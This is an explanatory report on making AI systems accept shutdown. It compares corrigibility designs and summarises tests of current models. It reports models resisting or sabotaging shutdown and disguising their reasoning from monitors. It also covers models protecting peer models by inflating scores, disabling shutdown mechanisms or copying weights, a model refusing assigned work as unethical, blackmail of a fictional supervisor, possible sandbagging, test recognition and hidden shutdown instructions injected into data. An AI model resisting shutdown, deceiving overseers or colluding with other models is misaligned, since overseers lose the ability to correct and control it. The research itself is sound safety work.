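In Hudson's grid experiments, ordinary training produced agents that avoided updates, and the conversion prevented this. Hudson also tried the idea on language models by changing only their instructions. The models were then far less likely to disguise their written reasoning to escape a monitor that could shut them down. This result shows that models can follow such a rule when somebody explains it. It is weaker evidence that training a large model on the converted reward would work, since the model would need to make good predictions about refusals that never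 happen.

The conversion covers only updates that arrive through channels the designers have named. If staff cut the power instead, the AI's ability to refuse messages doesn't protect it, so its original goal again gives it a reason to guard the power cable. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the power switch one of the channels. Blocking a channel must also have at least a small downside for the AI, because the method doesn't discourage blocking that has none. An AI built this way can also refuse a shutdown. Only a small bonus makes it accept, so a fault in learning that bonus could be serious.

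### An AI whose goal is shutdown

The most direct way to stop an AI from resisting shutdown is to make shutdown its goal. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), Martin and others described such an agent in 2016. It receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero. If it loses 1 point per step, working for ten steps scores −10 and shutting down immediately scores 0, so it shuts down immediately, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

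*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes an AI whose main goal would be to shut itself down and whose second goal would be to help people. The designers would put the off switch where the AI could reach it only if it were dangerously capable. A weaker system would therefore help people instead, and one that had become too powerful would shut itself down, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high.

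Conitzer would put the AI inside two barriers, with the shutdown switch between them. The outer barrier should be as strong as possible, and the inner one just weak enough that any worrying ability would get the AI through it. For instance, the designers could set up a public website that triggers a shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the internet, or learned to talk people into visiting websites for it, it would use that ability to shut itself down.

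This design does not require anyone to decide on a shutdown. Conitzer points out that other approaches rely on people to judge whether an AI is dangerous and then act, although they may be tempted to keep its benefits. A safety valve can shut the system down despite that temptation, but the owner can then restart it behind a stronger inner barrier. If the owner does this after every shutdown, the AI may eventually be able to do great harm before it can reach its switch. Conitzer fears an arms race between developers willing to take ever larger risks in this way.

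The goal itself is dangerous if the AI pursues it in the wrong way. Conitzer's examples include:

- It might destroy the world in order to shut itself down.
- It might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure that it stays off.
- It might delay, and use the time to change the world so that its plan can't fail.
- It might help other AIs to shut down, on the reasoning that similar systems would then do the same for it.

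Designers could tell the AI to stop quickly and without side effects, but they would have to specify what that means. They also can't be sure that a system will pursue the goals they give it in the intended order. A language model previously trained to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the second goal. Finally, an AI that has failed to reach its switch for years may succeed after people have come to depend on it.

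*Shutdown-Seeking AI*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, makes a similar proposal, in which dangerous abilities would let the AI reach its off switch. The paper also discusses offering access to the switch as a reward for finished work, as does Conitzer. The reward gives a capable AI a reason to do the job, but it depends on a promise, and the controller of a valuable system has a strong reason to ask for one more task. This is the commitment problem again, with the AI as the party that may not believe the promise. An AI that stopped believing the promise would have good reason to get itself shut down some other way, perhaps by frightening people into it.

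### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. If developers train an AI both to be corrigible and to cure cancer, the two aims can conflict, and training may end up favouring the cure. Under Harms's proposal, the AI would work on a cure only because the people in charge had asked for one, and would stop if they asked it to.

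Harms hopes that a roughly corrigible AI would be good enough to start with, because it should help its developers find the ways in which it is not corrigible, so its faults would shrink over time. This could fail if one of the faults is a tendency to hide faults. Developers also need to recognise corrigible behaviour before they can reward it, and people may disagree about what it is in unfamiliar situations. Harms also needs the AI to understand when people would rather it got on with the work, to avoid the endless button-checking that worried Soares and colleagues.

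An AI with no other values would not refuse to help its controller seize power. This design therefore removes the safeguard that Davidson and colleagues wanted, but makes it more likely that the controller can switch the AI off. That is a good trade only if people trust the controller more than the AI's judgement.

### The designs compared

In the table, protecting the switch includes keeping it working, because an agent with no reason to break it may still let it decay.

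| Design | Does the agent protect the switch? | Do its successors accept shutdown? | Does the method scale to current training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST-agency | It won't pay to disable the switch, or to repair it | No guarantee | Partly; language models with up to 8 billion weights learned it for simple choices |
| Ranked objectives | It keeps a working switch working, but loses points for repairing a broken one | Yes in theory, within the error limits | Unproven; developers must learn five separate scores accurately |
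| Corrigibility transformation | It has no reason to block named channels if that costs anything, and no reason to maintain them | Only with an extension to the method | Partly; it worked in small grids and through instructions to language models |
| Safety valve | It wants to use the switch, and may use it too soon or too violently | No; creating other systems is one of the dangers | Unproven; developers can't reliably set a model's main goal |
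| Corrigibility as the only goal | Yes, if training succeeds | Yes, if training succeeds | Unproven; there is no agreed measure to train on |

Developers could combine some of these designs. Conitzer suggests adding a safety valve to other methods as a last resort, and Thornley also expects developers to use POST as a backup to other defences. But POST and a safety valve are incompatible, because a POST agent has no preference about when it stops, while an AI behind a safety valve prefers to stop as soon as it can.

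### Did researchers ask for too much?

All these designs respond to requirements that cover any shutdown, however trivial. Thorstad argues that people who worry about human extinction need only an AI that, if its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, stops when asked and doesn't try to prevent the request. He also drops the rule that an AI must not cause its own shutdown, since an AI that encourages people to stop it before it does terrible harm is behaving well.

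Under this narrower standard, finishing a set of maths problems after being told to stop does not show that a model is dangerous. Developers might also avoid much of the safety tax, because they would not need to make an AI neutral about shutdown in every task.

The likely reply is that nobody can tell in advance which shutdown requests are important. At society's threshold of 1% in the earlier example, about 99 of every 100 justified shutdowns interrupt a system that would have done no harm. An AI that meets only the narrow standard could ignore all 99, and would obey in the remaining case only if it recognised the danger. Some of the systems that most need an off switch are wrong about how dangerous they are. The standard also leaves out disasters that fall short of an existential catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack.

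Thorstad could widen the standard to cover any request that people make because of a serious risk. That would answer most of the reply but bring back much of the original problem, since the AI would have to obey people whose fears it thought mistaken.

Hudson's point about cost is harder to dismiss. The controller chooses whether to build an AI that accepts shutdown, and loses money if the design makes the AI less useful. In a close race, the controller may reject even a small loss of performance. A design with a weaker guarantee and almost no cost, which Hudson claims to offer, might therefore prevent more harm than a stronger one that no leading company adopts.

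## Tests of whether current models accept shutdown

Developers can't tell from a language model's training how it will respond to an order to stop. Researchers try to find out by giving models a simulated job, announcing a shutdown partway through, and counting how often the models go along with it.

### The Palisade experiment

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published a well-known test of this kind in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad describes it, thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model saw a notice that running the command again would shut it down. It could run the command anyway or interfere with the shutdown first. The researchers counted resistance only when a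 model went on to answer further problems, so failed attempts to avoid shutdown did not count.

With no instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they wrote that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

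Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown from 93% to 97%. The figures probably come from different conditions, because Palisade also tested the instruction in both the user's message and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

Thorstad objects that this is one study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He thinks the results for the other twelve models may even be evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the runs that included an instruction to allow shutdown, but without it, two of the twelve resisted about 90% of the time.

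### Were the instructions to blame?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test from 2025, designed to find out why models resist shutdown. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
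|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply after receiving the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned completing the task or at least saving its progress. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The researchers concluded that it had been unclear to the models which of two instructions took priority, and that the test provides little evidence about any drive to survive. They also found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective than their own. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small one-week replication, leaves open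 whether resistance would return under more pressure, even with clear instructions.

The objection explains much of the behaviour, but the instructions in the second condition were not very ambiguous. The researchers had told Gemini that it must comply, and in 16% of runs it still did something else first. A perfect score over 1,000 runs also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a model that failed 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting one. Someone who has to stop a system in an emergency can't go back and improve the instructions it started with.

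Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. In October 2026 the Chinese organisation Fangcun AI gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a similar series of maths problems. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model disabled the shutdown mechanism in 39% of runs after a warning alone, but in 2.56% after a clear instruction to allow shutdown.

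A month later, Concordia AI of Beijing published an assessment of the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without added guardrails, the model interfered with its shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that DeepSeek paid for the assessment but could not change or veto the findings. ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג* adds that Concordia found the model had only limited ability to copy itself or deceive people. V4 Pro has open weights, so users can run it without guardrails.

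### Shutdown requests in the middle of ordinary work

The maths test covers only one situation, in which the model can't check who sent the notice. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and attackers hide false instructions in it, so an agent that ignores an unexplained order to stop may be doing what its owner wants.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, published a method that turns existing records of agents' work into shutdown tests. Elliott Thornley, who proposed POST, is one of the authors. The method works as follows:

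1. Take a record of an agent working on a programming task.
2. Cut it off at some point and insert a shutdown request.
3. Show the result to the model being tested and see what it does next.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It can also ask for a digital signature check to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator. The test blocks any further work on the task, so it measures what a model tries to do.

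The researchers used 50 records from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (sessions with actual developers). They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten interruption points per record, making 63,000 tests in total. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model resisted. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid an unauthorised request in data that the model read, so stopping was the wrong response.

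| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
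| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models got a direct order and could check its source, they resisted much less often than in Palisade's first condition. But the rates with a signature check leave out replies in which the model neither stopped nor resisted, such as empty or malformed ones, whereas the researchers counted every failure to stop as resistance in the runs without a check. Qwen clearly chose to stop in only 74% of its Terminal-Bench tests.

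If the same rule were applied to both sets of runs, removing the check would raise Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench from 26% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from 6% to 23%. These increases are smaller than they appear in the table. DeepSeek's rate would fall from 28.5% to 6.7%, so the check does not seem to help every model.

Gemini rarely resisted genuine requests to stop, but the hidden ones also stopped it in 26 of 32 cases. An attacker could use this weakness to halt agents that a company or hospital relies on, so developers can't just train models to obey any message that tells them to stop.

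On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for resisting was suspicion of the request (39% of resisting responses), but few of those models used the signature check to verify it. Another 22% prioritised the task. On SWE-chat, 61% of resisting responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been clumsy attempts to obey, since about a fifth of resisting responses on SWE-chat accepted the request but chose the command for postponing it.

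*ShutdownMod* also addresses the worry that models recognise artificial tests. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. The other two collections scored 0.95 and 0.98. Without the shutdown exchange, the SWE-chat transcripts scored only 0.43, so the exchange makes them look much more like tests.

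The method does not measure whether a model would tamper with a shutdown mechanism. This may partly explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted in at most 8.5% of these tests, compared with 40% in Concordia's tests. The two groups may also have used different versions of the model.

### Models that keep other models running

In March 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models the job of evaluating another model or managing the files that held its weights. If they did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that all seven sometimes protected the other model without being asked. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server.

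Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a good history. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would lead to the other model's shutdown and called it unethical. The presence of another model also affected how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, and in 1% when it was alone.

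*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the researchers define this "peer preservation" only by behaviour, and do not claim that the models are conscious or have social motives. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training text, or applying a rule against harm too broadly. The scenarios were set in a fictional company, which may have encouraged role-play. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied weights when the researchers ran similar scenarios in software that companies use for agents.

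This behaviour could keep people from ordering a shutdown in the first place. If one of the AI systems OpenAI uses as monitors hid another model's misbehaviour, for example, staff might never learn that they had a reason to shut that model down. Dawn Song, who led the research, therefore recommends monitoring what such systems write in their reasoning as well as what they do.

### Why a model might not stop

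A model that fails to stop may be trying to finish its task, may have misread the order, or may value continuing to run. These explanations lead to different predictions.

If a model resists shutdown only to finish its task, it should accept shutdown once the task is over or no longer matters. All three models in Google DeepMind's test did so after submitting their answers. In each of the three collections in *ShutdownMod*, models resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled, at rates between 0.3% and 1.1%. Palisade also favours this explanation. Its researchers think reinforcement learning teaches some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

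Clearer wording and proof of who sent the shutdown order removed most of the resistance in these tests, as we would expect if the models had misread the order. But some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still put the task first, which misreading does not explain.

If a model values its own operation, it should resist shutdown even with no task left, and more strongly when the shutdown is permanent. Telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced did not make it resist more, though it may not have believed this. A better test might be to promise the model that another system will finish the job. A model that cares only about the result would then have no reason to resist, but one that values running still would. Researchers could also offer a model a way to keep running that would ruin its task.

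Peer preservation is hard to explain as an attempt to finish the task, because the models failed at their assigned job in order to protect another model. It is also not good evidence that a model values its own operation.

A reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that it is not reassuring to explain a model's avoidance of shutdown by its wish to finish the task. The reader said that theorists expect an agent with almost any goal to reason like a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a maths test, and that a clear instruction prevents only one of the harmful things such reasoning could lead to. One of the researchers replied that protecting one assigned task is different from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and that the experiment is not evidence of that tendency.

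The order fails in either case, but the remedy differs. Better instructions can correct a misunderstanding, while a habit of finishing the task no matter what probably needs different training. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends paying attention to the program that runs a model, because a model's attempt to resist has no effect unless that program carries it out. A program that cuts off the model's output, as OpenAI's Control Room does, can stop the model whether or not it complies. That protection is much weaker if the model can interfere with the program or copy itself elsewhere.

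### What developers report about their own models

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a report called a system card. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4 that every version it had tested could be made to act inappropriately to preserve itself, according to Quartz. In one experiment from that time, the model blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that behaviour like this came largely from prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language, which companies hardly ever use, Kahn reports.

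A system card's overall risk assessment may not show how a model behaves in a particular shutdown test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain, unsigned order to stop. Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of 50 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 stopped every time. Sonnet 5 had no way to check the order, so the result does not contradict the card, but it would matter to a company that planned to stop its agents with a simple message.

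OpenAI published extensive results suggesting that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its earlier models. But according to Transformer, the company warned that if the model secretly and deliberately underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results show.

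### When a model recognises a test

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's written reasoning to tell them whether it has noticed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem for a later model, and that the AI systems used to evaluate it come largely from the same family and may share its assumptions.

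Recognising a test can change a result in either direction. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the basic shutdown notice, it generated text questioning whether the notice was part of the real puzzle, so it might have resisted less in ordinary work. Other models may behave better when they recognise a test. *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* (2026) describes an experiment, unrelated to shutdown, in which GPT-5.6 controlled an armed robot in a simulation. GPT-5.6 shot a man who was attacking a worker in seven of ten runs, but in one of ten when the researchers told it that the events were simulated.

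Suppose a model always resists shutdown unless it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, it has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 of them without resisting. If it recognises 99.9%, it has about a 90% chance. As models get better at spotting tests, a perfect score becomes weaker evidence that they would accept a real shutdown.

### From today's models to stronger ones

The tests also don't show a consistent trend in resistance as models become more capable. In Palisade's experiment, the three most capable models resisted most often. In *ShutdownMod*, the relatively small Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest resistance rate in two of the three collections, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 almost never resisted. Better training may explain the low rates, but the tasks and instructions differed too, so neither result is good evidence of what the next model will do.

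A low rate may also be less reassuring when many agents are running. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted in 0.3% of the Terminal-Bench tests. At that rate, about three of 1,000 agents ordered to stop would try to continue. That may be harmless for coding assistants whose host can cut them off, but not for systems that can copy themselves.

A stronger system may have options that today's models lack. It might cooperate only until it was likely to win a fight with its overseers, or persuade people that there was no reason to stop it. Biyani and colleagues point out that their method would rate a model as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown.
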